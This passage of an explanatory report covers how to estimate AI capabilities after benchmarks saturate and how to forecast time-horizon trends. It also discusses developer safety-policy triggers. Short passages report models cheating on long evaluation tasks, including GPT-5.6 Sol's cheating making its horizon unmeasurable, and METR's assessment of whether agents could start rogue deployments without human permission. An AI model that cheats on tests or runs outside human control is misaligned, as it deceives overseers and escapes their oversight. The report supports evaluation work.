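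Turning an average into a chance of finishing is harder. If all 32 steps are equally hard and a run ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps implies about a 95% chance of passing each step and roughly a one-in-five chance of finishing. An average of 22 implies nearly a one-in-two chance of finishing. The observed rates were lower, at 0 in 10 and 3 in 10 respectively. With so few runs, the gaps could be due to chance, but they are also what we would expect if a few steps were much harder than the rest and stopped most runs.

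A run's stopping point can also mislead testers about which skill the model lacks. Mythos Preview failed on another AISI range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on operational technology (systems that control physical equipment). AISI cautioned against concluding that the model was weak at such attacks, because it had got stuck on ordinary IT steps. A month later, AISI announced that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later version from the same model's development) had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

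Step counts also depend on when the tester stops the run. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and the models were still completing more steps as they approached the limit. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps is therefore a lower bound on what it could do with a higher limit.

Partial credit also works outside cybersecurity. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 35 tasks that required them to run experiments. Progress scores ranked the agents in the same order as success rates, although part of that agreement may be automatic if successful runs count towards both. Partial credit is more informative on the optimisation tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each succeeded on 10% of these, and their average attainments were 0.30 and 0.26, too close to say which agent is better. The other four low-scoring agents never succeeded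 and had average attainments of at most 0.08, which shows that they were far from success rather than just short of it.

### When a model passes every hard task

The earlier formula applies in reverse when a model passes every attempt. After n passes in a row, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is at least 0.05^(1/n). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a case from May 2026 in which Mythos Preview passed every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's main cybersecurity suite, each of which takes a person eight hours or more. If the six are a fair sample, its success rate on similar tasks is at least 61%. Showing 80% reliability would take 14 different tasks without a failure.

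The passes also give a lower bound on the time horizon. If each of the six tasks took ten hours and the slope of the success curve is 1, a model with a 50% horizon below about 15 hours would have less than a 5% chance of passing all six. Passes alone set no upper limit, so a program fitting the horizon will increase its estimate indefinitely unless the model fails at least one task.

AISI says that without a token cap, models succeed so often that their time horizons become impossible to calculate. It therefore limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models fail more often. GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one of the six long tasks under the cap but solved it every time without the cap. The cap allows fair comparisons between models, but the resulting horizon understates what they can do with more tokens.

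When analysts fit a trend across models, they discard evidence about the strongest model if they leave out a result such as METR's "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, but they flatten the trend if they enter it as exactly 16 hours. Suppose that horizons have grown from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 hours at four-month intervals. Eight months later, when the trend predicts 32 hours, a new model passes every task and is recorded as "at least 16 hours". Treating that as exactly 16 lengthens the fitted doubling time from 4 months to 4.9, so progress appears to slow only because the test had no harder tasks.

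The remedy is a censored regression, which enters the result as a bound. An ordinary measurement contributes the probability of its exact value to the fit, whereas a ceiling result contributes the probability of any value at or above the limit L:

P(horizon ≥ L) = Φ((a + bt − log L)/σ).

Here a + bt is the logarithm of the horizon that the trend predicts for release date t, σ is the usual scatter around the trend, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lower bound of 16 hours hardly affects the trend line when the trend already predicts 32 hours, but it would have raised the line if the trend had predicted 9 hours. The bound should be chosen cautiously. METR's interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so the data don't support treating 16 hours as a certain minimum.

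### What correct answers reveal

When several models pass every task, testers still have the transcripts, which record what each model wrote and did. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and other organisations tested whether transcripts could predict performance on harder tasks.

The researchers recreated saturation with old data. For each half-year, they used models from the previous half-year as references and counted a task as saturated if the three strongest references had all solved it. They gave the prediction methods transcripts from up to 100 saturated tasks in each field, and included only transcripts that ended in a correct answer, so scores could not distinguish the models. They then measured each new model's true capability on the remaining, harder tasks, using item response theory, a statistical model that estimates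 ability and difficulty together. The main test included 16 new models, eight each from late 2025 and early 2026, and covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The most successful method was pairwise judging. A language model sees two correct transcripts for the same task and has to say which came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders. Comparisons between reference models, whose capability is already known, show how strongly the judge's preferences track real differences. If the judge picks one model w times out of n, the method converts this to

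ℓ = log[(w + 1)/(n − w + 1)] = k × (difference in capability),

where k is the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the judge prefers a new model to a reference in 74 of 98 judgments. The value of ℓ is then log 3, about 1.1. If k is 2, the new model is 0.55 units more capable than the reference. The final estimate averages many such comparisons, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge was more accurate.

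The baseline assigned every new model the average capability of the references. Its mean squared error was 1.37, compared with 0.26 for pairwise judging. The other methods used simple features such as length and word choice, embeddings (numerical summaries of the text), or a judge's rating of one transcript at a time.

| Mean squared error | Pairwise judging | Single ratings | Embeddings | Simple features | Baseline |
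|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.14 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 0.70 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.26 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| Science | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Maths | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| All fields | 0.26 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.37 |

An error of 0.26 means a typical prediction was off by about half a unit. The best coding models in the study gained about 0.8 units between late 2025 and early 2026, so the method can detect a jump of that size but can't reliably rank two models of similar ability. The fivefold improvement over the baseline also overstates the method's advantage, because the baseline ignores the fact that new models are usually better than old ones.

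After accounting for uncertainty in the predictions, the researchers found that pairwise judging was clearly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity. In those fields a model works through a long series of actions, so two successful attempts can differ in many ways, while correct science answers are often short. The researchers also ran a stricter test, closer to a benchmark that every model passes, using only tasks that every reference and target model had solved. The error in coding was still just 0.19 times the baseline's, but in science it was 1.18 times, slightly worse than guessing the average.

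The method relies heavily on seeing the model's reasoning. Hiding it roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science, and many developers don't release the full reasoning of their strongest models. Even with the reasoning hidden, the method still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging the models from one half-year cost $55 to $105, far less than writing and timing new tasks.

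It is less clear what the judge is responding to. In one physics example, it preferred the stronger model's answer in both orders because that answer included an explicit derivation, but it missed an error in the derivation. A model that learned to write longer derivations might therefore look more capable without being more capable. Adding more tasks does not always help, since a judge with a consistent bias will repeat it on each one.

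The references also have to be recent. In science, the error for the early-2026 models was 0.25 with references from late 2025, but 10.39 with references from 2023.

Pairwise judging failed worst in early 2025, on the first models in the study trained to reason at length before answering. In mathematics, its squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others. The judge placed every reasoning model 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, so anyone relying on it at the time would have missed a sharp rise in mathematical ability. Removing the reasoning text only reduced the error to 3.37. Over all eight models, pairwise judging had a larger error than the baseline (3.97 against 3.41).

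## Carrying the last result forward

The simplest way to fill a gap between evaluations is persistence, which means keeping the last result. A weather forecaster using persistence predicts that tomorrow will be as warm as today. The estimate stays the same, but the uncertainty around it should grow with time, because more may have changed since the test.

### Persistence as a random walk

Statisticians model persistence as a random walk. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so let y be the logarithm of the horizon to base 2, which rises by 1 each time the horizon doubles. In a random walk without drift,

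y(t + 1) = y(t) + ε,

where t counts months and ε is a random change with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A rise and a fall are equally likely, so the best forecast for any later month is today's value. The monthly changes partly cancel out, so after k months the standard deviation of the forecast error is σ√k. The error after four months is typically twice as large as after one.

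A random walk with drift adds a steady change, d, every month:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + d + ε.

The forecast for k months ahead is then y(t) + kd. If horizons double every 131 days, or 4.3 months, d is 1/4.3, or about 0.23.

Suppose the best models had a horizon of 4 hours six months ago, and σ is 0.5 (chosen for illustration). Without drift, today's estimate is still 4 hours, with a 95% interval from 45 minutes to 21 hours. With drift, it is 10.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 2 to 56 hours. Both intervals include the eight-hour threshold from the earlier examples, but the estimated chance that the models have passed it is 21% without drift and 63% with it.

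Persistence is cheap and requires no theory of what causes progress, so forecasters use it as the baseline that a more elaborate method has to beat. They often express the comparison as a skill score:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the method)/(mean squared error of persistence).

A perfect method scores 1, and a method no better than persistence scores 0. Scoring above 0 can be hard. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that leading exchange rate models predicted no better than a random walk. Persistence is much easier to beat for AI capabilities, because they have risen fairly steadily. The study of transcripts from saturated benchmarks used a baseline similar to persistence, and pairwise judging has a skill of 0.81 against it.

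Adding drift improves the forecast only if the analyst can estimate it precisely enough. With n months of past data, the estimate of d has a standard error of σ/√n. Adding the drift reduces the average squared error when d is larger than σ/√n, which means when n is larger than (σ/d)². In the example above, five months of data would be enough, and METR's measurements go back years. An analyst who still prefers persistence for the best models must therefore expect progress to slow sharply. If progress did stop, persistence would be exactly right, and the forecast with drift would be 2.6 times too high after six months.

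### The best models after a gap

If horizons double every D days, after a gap of g days the old value is too low by a factor of 2^(g/D). Analysts have fitted doubling times from 89 to 207 days to METR's data, depending largely on which years they include. The table shows how far too low the old value is for three of these doubling times.

| Gap | Doubling every 207 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
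|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 12 months | 3.4 | 6.9 | 17 |

For the first few months, this error is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. The upper limit of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. The error reaches that size after about three and a half months at the fastest rate, five at the middle rate and eight at the slowest. Until then, the true value will usually still fall within the old result's full interval, so it is safer to quote that interval than the central estimate alone.

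The capability of the best models jumps when a developer releases a better one, so a persistence forecast is exactly right until the next release and may be badly wrong the day after. Its errors are nearly all underestimates, because the best result so far can fall only if a developer withdraws a model or a tester revises a score down. A symmetrical interval around the old value therefore gives too much weight to a decline.

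An evaluator can reduce the risk of misuse by dating the result and stating which way it is likely to move. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. It limited this judgment to the period from 16 February to 16 March, said it expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially in the coming months, and tentatively planned a repeat for late 2026. Someone who cited the report in December as evidence about current agents would be relying on a nine-month-old result. At the rates above, time horizons would grow between 2.5 and 8.5 times in those nine months.

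### One model whose weights do not change

Persistence is much safer for a fixed model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) stay the same. The main risk is that people later get more out of it by writing better scaffolds, connecting it to new tools or letting it work for longer.

A larger token budget can considerably improve a model's performance. In a 2026 study of simulated cyberattacks, AISI and its collaborators gave models from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. On the 32-step corporate network described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of a plateau, and the operator needed no special skill to get the improvement. If the same relationship held for another tenfold increase, Opus 4.6 would average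 about 22 steps, which is what Claude Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million tokens. That extrapolation may fail if a few hard steps stop the model regardless of budget. Still, as tokens get cheaper, ordinary users may later be able to afford a budget that only a well-funded laboratory could afford at release.

Better scaffolds don't always help. In February 2026 METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the developers' own programming tools, and found no significant improvement in time horizon over METR's standard scaffolds. This fits the small differences METR found when it changed its testing software. The large gain for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows started from a much weaker set-up. How much a fixed model's estimate might rise therefore depends heavily on how good the original elicitation was, and a tester who used a simple scaffold and a small budget should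 allow for a larger rise.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, takes account of this. OpenAI tests with the best "presently-available" scaffolds and with versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests. If it plans to release a model's weights, it should also test what fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) can add. Even so, it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. It commits to watching for new techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed, but sets no date for doing so.

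The estimate for one model can also change because testers gather more evidence. OpenAI first judged that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, and later decided that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, attributed the change to new evidence and additional evaluations rather than to any improvement in the model. The first judgment was sensible, but anyone who carried it forward unchanged would have stayed uncertain about a question OpenAI had since resolved.

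A developer may also replace a model's weights without changing the product name, in which case an old result describes the previous model.

### When an old result can stand for a new model

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "relative capability assessment" for judging a new model by comparison with one already evaluated, and describes two ways it can justify a release. The new model may be less capable in all areas than a model the developer considered safe without safeguards, or it may be about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, and the developer applies similar ones. Such comparisons rely partly on general abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, which tend to rise and fall with specialised ones. The Forum warns that two models may have similar general scores even though one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk, a problem that saturated benchmarks make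 worse.

Nine of the twelve developer policies published by December 2025 specify when or how often to evaluate, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The rules differ in what they compare and how much they leave to judgment.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each release. The report covers every publicly deployed model and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment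 or automated research. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies doing so. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so the reporting schedule is the only trigger that an outsider can easily check.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was more specific. After a preliminary assessment, a model needed a comprehensive one if it was "notably more capable" than the last model given a comprehensive assessment. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power, with better algorithms counted as extra power) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation improvements. The current policy gives a ninefold yearly rise in effective compute as an example of baseline progress. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so a model would reach the six-month threshold first.

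OpenAI's framework compares the new model with a danger threshold rather than with the previous model. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless OpenAI has already addressed the threshold's risks in a report on its safeguards. This includes every new frontier model for external release. It also includes an existing model if OpenAI changes how people can use it, for instance by letting them fine-tune it, such that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

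The presumption is reversed for smaller changes. If OpenAI distils (trains a smaller model to imitate), fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has already found to be below its High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. But OpenAI may need to test the new version to find out whether there is such a reason. These details may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold.

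In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in 2024, Google DeepMind also set numerical intervals, aiming to evaluate its models for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions replaced these figures with an alert threshold, which DeepMind sets low enough for its tests to give a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. The necessary margin depends on how fast models improve and how often DeepMind tests them. Suppose the dangerous level were a time horizon of eight hours, with tests every six months. If horizons double every 131 days, the threshold would have to be about three hours, and if they double every 89 days, just under two.

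The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, contains the most explicit test of similarity. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk than a safe reference model, typically one that has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, if three conditions hold. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must not know of any difference between the two models, such as in capabilities or safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk. Developers choose the trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life, and the Code's suggested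 options include elapsed time and training compute.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the Code. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe the risk has changed. Under the first exemption, OpenAI carries the last result forward for a fixed model, which is reasonable only if it counts gains from better tools and larger budgets as changes in capability.

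### How hard it is to show similarity

A small benchmark can easily miss a real improvement. Suppose the old model passes 50% of tasks and the new one 55%, and a tester gives each model 200 independent tasks. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 17% of the time.

A better test requires evidence that the models are similar. The tester chooses the largest acceptable gain, say five percentage points, and declares the models similar only if the data rule out anything larger. If the two models really are equal, the tester needs about 1,240 tasks per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain above five points with 95% confidence. Giving both models the same tasks reduces this number, because differences in task difficulty then partly cancel out. Few dangerous-capability tests have close to that many tasks, so a claim of similarity usually also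 depends on what the developer knows about how it trained the new model.

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum: Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) gives an example of this reasoning. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are aimed mainly at weapons misuse, and released Opus 4.1 eleven weeks later. It described Opus 4.1 as an incremental improvement that met neither criterion for "notably more capable", because effective compute had not risen fourfold and six months of improvements had not accumulated. Anthropic's policy therefore did not require a comprehensive assessment, but the company ran automated tests anyway and kept the ASL-3 safeguards.

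This is a good use of persistence. The gap was short, the same company had built both models, and new tests supported the comparison. The safeguards were also already in place, so a modest underestimate would not have left Opus 4.1 without them. The argument was weaker for the next threshold up, which would have required stronger protections. It assumed that Opus 4 was far enough below that threshold for an incremental improvement not to reach it, and that assumption becomes less safe with each new release that relies on it.

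### Many small steps

A rule that compares each model only with the one before can miss any amount of progress. Suppose a developer must re-evaluate when a new model's time horizon is more than 1.5 times its predecessor's. It releases a model every six weeks, each with a horizon 25% longer than the last, so the horizon doubles about every 131 days. No release triggers an evaluation, but after eight of them, in less than a year, the horizon has grown sixfold.

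The developer can avoid this by comparing each release with the last model it fully evaluated. The second release in the example then has a horizon 1.56 times the reference model's, which triggers an evaluation. Anthropic's earlier policy did this by measuring the fourfold rise from the last comprehensive assessment. The EU Code has a similar effect as long as the developer keeps the same reference model, because small gains then add up to a score clearly higher than the reference's.

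Anthropic's current wording is less protective on this point because it compares a new model with every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including in a system card. A release that comes with a brief analysis joins the comparison group for the next one, so a series of modest gains might never require a separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem, but the evidence can still be about seven months old, since a report may describe models as they stood 30 days before publication and the next may follow six months later. At the rates in the table, horizons would grow by a factor of two to five in that period. Grouping similar models could carry an old result even further, unless Anthropic runs new tests on some members of each group.

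OpenAI's threshold-based rule is less exposed, because a series of small steps eventually creates a plausible chance of reaching the threshold. Its weak point is the presumption for derived models, under which a fine-tuned version may inherit its parent's result. If the parent also inherited its result, nobody may have fully tested either model. This problem is likely to grow as more progress comes from small updates. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs.

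A developer can also give each result an expiry date. If the last full evaluation found a horizon h and the threshold is T, then successors on the trend reach the threshold after

D × log₂(T/h) days,

where D is the doubling time. For a threshold of eight hours and a measured horizon of one hour, that is 267 days at the fastest rate in the table and 621 at the slowest. It is safer to use the upper limit of the measurement's interval as h. If that limit is two hours, the result expires after 178 days at the fastest rate. For GPT-5, whose interval reached 480 minutes, the result would have expired on the day METR published it.

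## Extrapolating a trend to the present and the near future

How soon an old result goes out of date depends on the doubling time, which analysts estimate by fitting a line to past measurements. They can extend the same line to estimate what the best models can do today or may be able to do in a few months.

### Fitting the line

METR plots the 50% time horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits

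log₂ h = a + bt.

Here h is the horizon, t is the release date in days from some starting point, and b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. The usual method is least squares, which picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. METR fits the line to models that were state of the art when they came out, because it should describe the best models at each date. In January 2026, these were 11 of the 14 models METR had tested on its new suite.

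A doubling time calculated from only two models is unreliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed nine months later with 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days. Starting instead from GPT-5, which had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, gives a doubling time of 188 days. Fitting a line to many models reduces the influence of any one measurement.

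A straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes exponential growth, which METR has compared with other trends. In a linear trend, horizons gain the same number of minutes every month. In a hyperbolic trend, growth speeds up until the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. According to METR, an exponential trend fit the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than either. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because the ceiling can't be estimated from early data.

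The logistic curve deserves more caution than that, since its growth rate at horizon h is

b(1 − h/L),

where L is the ceiling. If the best models have a horizon of 12 hours and the ceiling is 120 hours, growth has slowed by only 10%. A doubling time of 131 days would have lengthened to about 146, too small a change to notice in METR's data. A good exponential fit therefore supports a forecast of a few months much better than one of several years.

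### Which years to include

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025. METR later calculated doubling times for different periods, using both its old task suite and Time Horizon 1.1.

| Models included | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting those models on the new suite. In the other rows, the new suite makes progress look faster because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

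The choice of period makes a large difference within months. Suppose the best models had a horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. By early October, 240 days later, the horizon would be

12 × 2^(240/D) hours,

where D is the doubling time in days. That comes to 27 hours if D is 207, 43 hours if D is 131, and 78 hours if D is 89. With a threshold of one 40-hour working week, the slowest trend says that models are still well short of it, and the fastest says that they have nearly doubled it.

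METR's confidence interval doesn't capture this disagreement. Its 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives a range of 34 to 57 hours in October. The three periods give a wider range, 27 to 78 hours, because the interval covers only how much one fit might change with different tasks, not the uncertainty about which years to fit.

A long period is best if growth has been steady, because it makes the slope more precise. When n models are spread evenly over a period of length P, the standard error of the slope is roughly

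σ√12/(P√n),

where σ is the usual scatter of models around the line. If models come out at a constant rate, halving the period also halves n, and the standard error rises by a factor of 2.8. The first signs of a faster trend in 2024 were accordingly weak. As *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out, METR's original estimate of that trend depended on only six models.

If growth has changed, however, a trend fitted to a long period gives a precise but wrong estimate of the current rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024, and that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. These changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. That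 timing gives forecasters a reason, beyond the fit itself, to give less weight to models from 2019.

For most purposes, the trend since 2023 is a sensible compromise, and the other trends can serve as slower and faster alternatives. Its estimated doubling time has changed little since METR corrected its fitting software. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected figure as about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

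METR's November 2026 update offers a rough check. Faisal reports that it put the horizons of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. If so, horizons grew from 12 to about 40 hours in the seven months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Astra, doubling about every 121 days, which is close to the middle trend. But the report is second-hand, the update used new tasks, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide.

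### The starting point and errors that tilt the line

An analyst can start a projection from the newest model's measured horizon or from the fitted line. Carrying Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes forward at a doubling every 131 days gives just under 8 hours for early February 2026, compared with the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6. Extended to October at the same rate, the lower figure becomes 28 hours and the higher one 43, so the gap grows from 4 hours to 15. Starting from the newest model uses the latest evidence, but it also carries forward any luck in that measurement, and a model that sets a record is more likely than most to have had its horizon overestimated.

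An error that affects every model equally moves the trend line up or down without changing the doubling time, but one that inflates only recent models' scores makes the line steeper. Undetected cheating probably has this second effect, because it is most common on long tasks, which barely affect older models' scores. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If a developer's newest models cheat more than its older ones and testers miss some of the cheating, progress will look faster than it is.

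Changes to the test suite can also change the slope of the trend line. The new suite gives a doubling time of 131 days, which is within the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. METR explains that this is weak evidence that the difference is just noise, because the interval reflects how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so their results should have been much closer.

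### METR's projection of November 2025

In November 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and projected how capable the company's models might become over the next six months. METR wanted a cautious upper limit rather than a best guess.

METR first checked that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fitted the existing trend, because a result far above it would have left little reason to expect the old growth rate to continue. The model's measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, slightly above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. The result fell between the horizons predicted by doubling times of seven months and four months. On two software projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours each, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts, as GPT-5 had.

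METR then resampled its task families, tasks and attempts, as it does to calculate a confidence interval. From each resample it estimated both the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the rate at which OpenAI's horizons had grown over the past few years. Estimating them together matters because their errors are related. A resample with many long tasks that happen to suit AI systems will help recent models most, so it will tend to raise both the current horizon and the growth rate. If y is the logarithm of the horizon and g is the growth rate, the variance of a projection k days ahead is

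Var(y) + k²Var(g) + 2k Cov(y, g).

Drawing the horizon and the growth rate from separate resamples would drop the last term. If that term is positive, as it probably is here, the upper limit would be too low.

METR also allowed for unreleased models. OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model in internal use before it released this one, so METR started each projection 60 days earlier. The projected horizon on date T was therefore

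h × 2^((T − t₀ + 60)/D),

where t₀ is the model's date, and h and D are the horizon and doubling time from that resample. At a doubling time of 131 days, the extra 60 days raise the projection by 37%. METR chose this figure before OpenAI gave it any information about the real delay.

Finally, for each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only one resample in 40 exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the model's measured horizon.

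A simpler calculation shows how cautious this was. The shifted starting date was about 207 days before the middle of April. To reach the upper limit of 13 hours 25 minutes in that time, horizons would have to double about every 90 days from the central estimate, but only every 172 days from the top of the model's interval. The upper limit therefore covers a typical measurement followed by very fast growth, or a serious underestimate followed by fairly slow growth, but not both a serious underestimate and very fast growth.

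METR believed that most other reasonable calculations would give an upper bound below 20 hours, as long as the trend held. It therefore used 20 hours as its upper bound when it judged the risk from these models to be low. Confidential information from OpenAI made METR more certain of that bound, but METR had not independently verified the company's statements.

The resamples accounted for the choice of tasks and the randomness in the model's attempts, but not for the possibility of an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. The real chance of a horizon above the 97.5th percentile was therefore not necessarily 2.5%. METR acknowledged this and added that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

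Checking the projection of 13 hours 25 minutes would also be difficult, because it was near or beyond the longest horizon the suite could measure. To estimate that limit, METR combined the results of all its models into an imaginary agent that matched the best model on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered faulty. METR treated these figures as a rough lower bound on what the suite could measure, though one biased upwards because the agent got the luckiest result on every task.

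The method was still an improvement on METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5, which covered "further incremental development", defined as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. A forecast that applies only if the gain is small can't be wrong about the size of the gain. When METR switched to a six-month period, it made a claim that later measurements could contradict.

### How the projection turned out

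OpenAI's public models stayed below the limit. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had an estimated horizon of about 6 hours. Understanding AI describes the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as twice the estimate for GPT-5.2. METR added GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart in February and GPT-5.4 in April, but Opus 4.6 kept the highest estimate until METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, so the estimates for both OpenAI models were below about 12 hours.

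METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, which makes the comparison less direct. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. If we adjust the projection by the same percentages, the limit rises to between 15 and 21 hours, so the OpenAI models were further below it than they appear from the raw figures.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. METR tested it in June 2026, before its release, and by METR's 60-day allowance OpenAI might have had a similar model in April. Sol's horizon was below the limit under METR's usual scoring rule, which counts cheating as failure, but far above it under the other two rules. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. METR's projection did not account for the possibility that a later model would cheat so much that its horizon could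 not be measured.

METR had fitted the growth rate to OpenAI's models and was projecting what OpenAI might build, so other developers' models aren't a direct test of the projection. But anyone who had used it as an upper limit for the whole industry might have been wrong before April 2026. METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March, and its estimate of at least 16 hours was above the unadjusted limit.

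The projection's success is also limited evidence for the method. An accurate 97.5% upper limit should hold 97.5% of the time, but a poor one that holds only 80% of the time will usually pass a single check too. One success therefore favours the good method over the poor one by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. We would learn more from a series of central forecasts, because their errors show how large the typical miss is and whether the misses tend to go in one direction.

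### A backtest of six forecasting methods

A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data and compares its forecasts with later results that the method was not given. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard.

Each method started from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two methods predicted a benchmark score directly. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used it to predict the score. That measure was either the model's Elo rating, which is calculated from people's votes between pairs of answers, or the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

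The intermediate step is useful because a percentage can't rise in a straight line forever. General ability can keep growing at a steady rate while the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. Time horizons avoid this problem because they have no fixed maximum.

After the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues used the method that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. Release dates are public, but developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used. They forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best AI agents would complete 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, and that agents with only basic elicitation would complete 54%.

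Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81%, so the higher forecast was a little too optimistic. That is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, especially since some of the benchmark's tests reject working solutions, which lowers scores. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because their method ignored the recent gains from letting models reason for longer. The backtest supports the forecast less than it may seem to, because it used ordinary language benchmarks, while the forecast was about agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

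### Detecting a change in the trend

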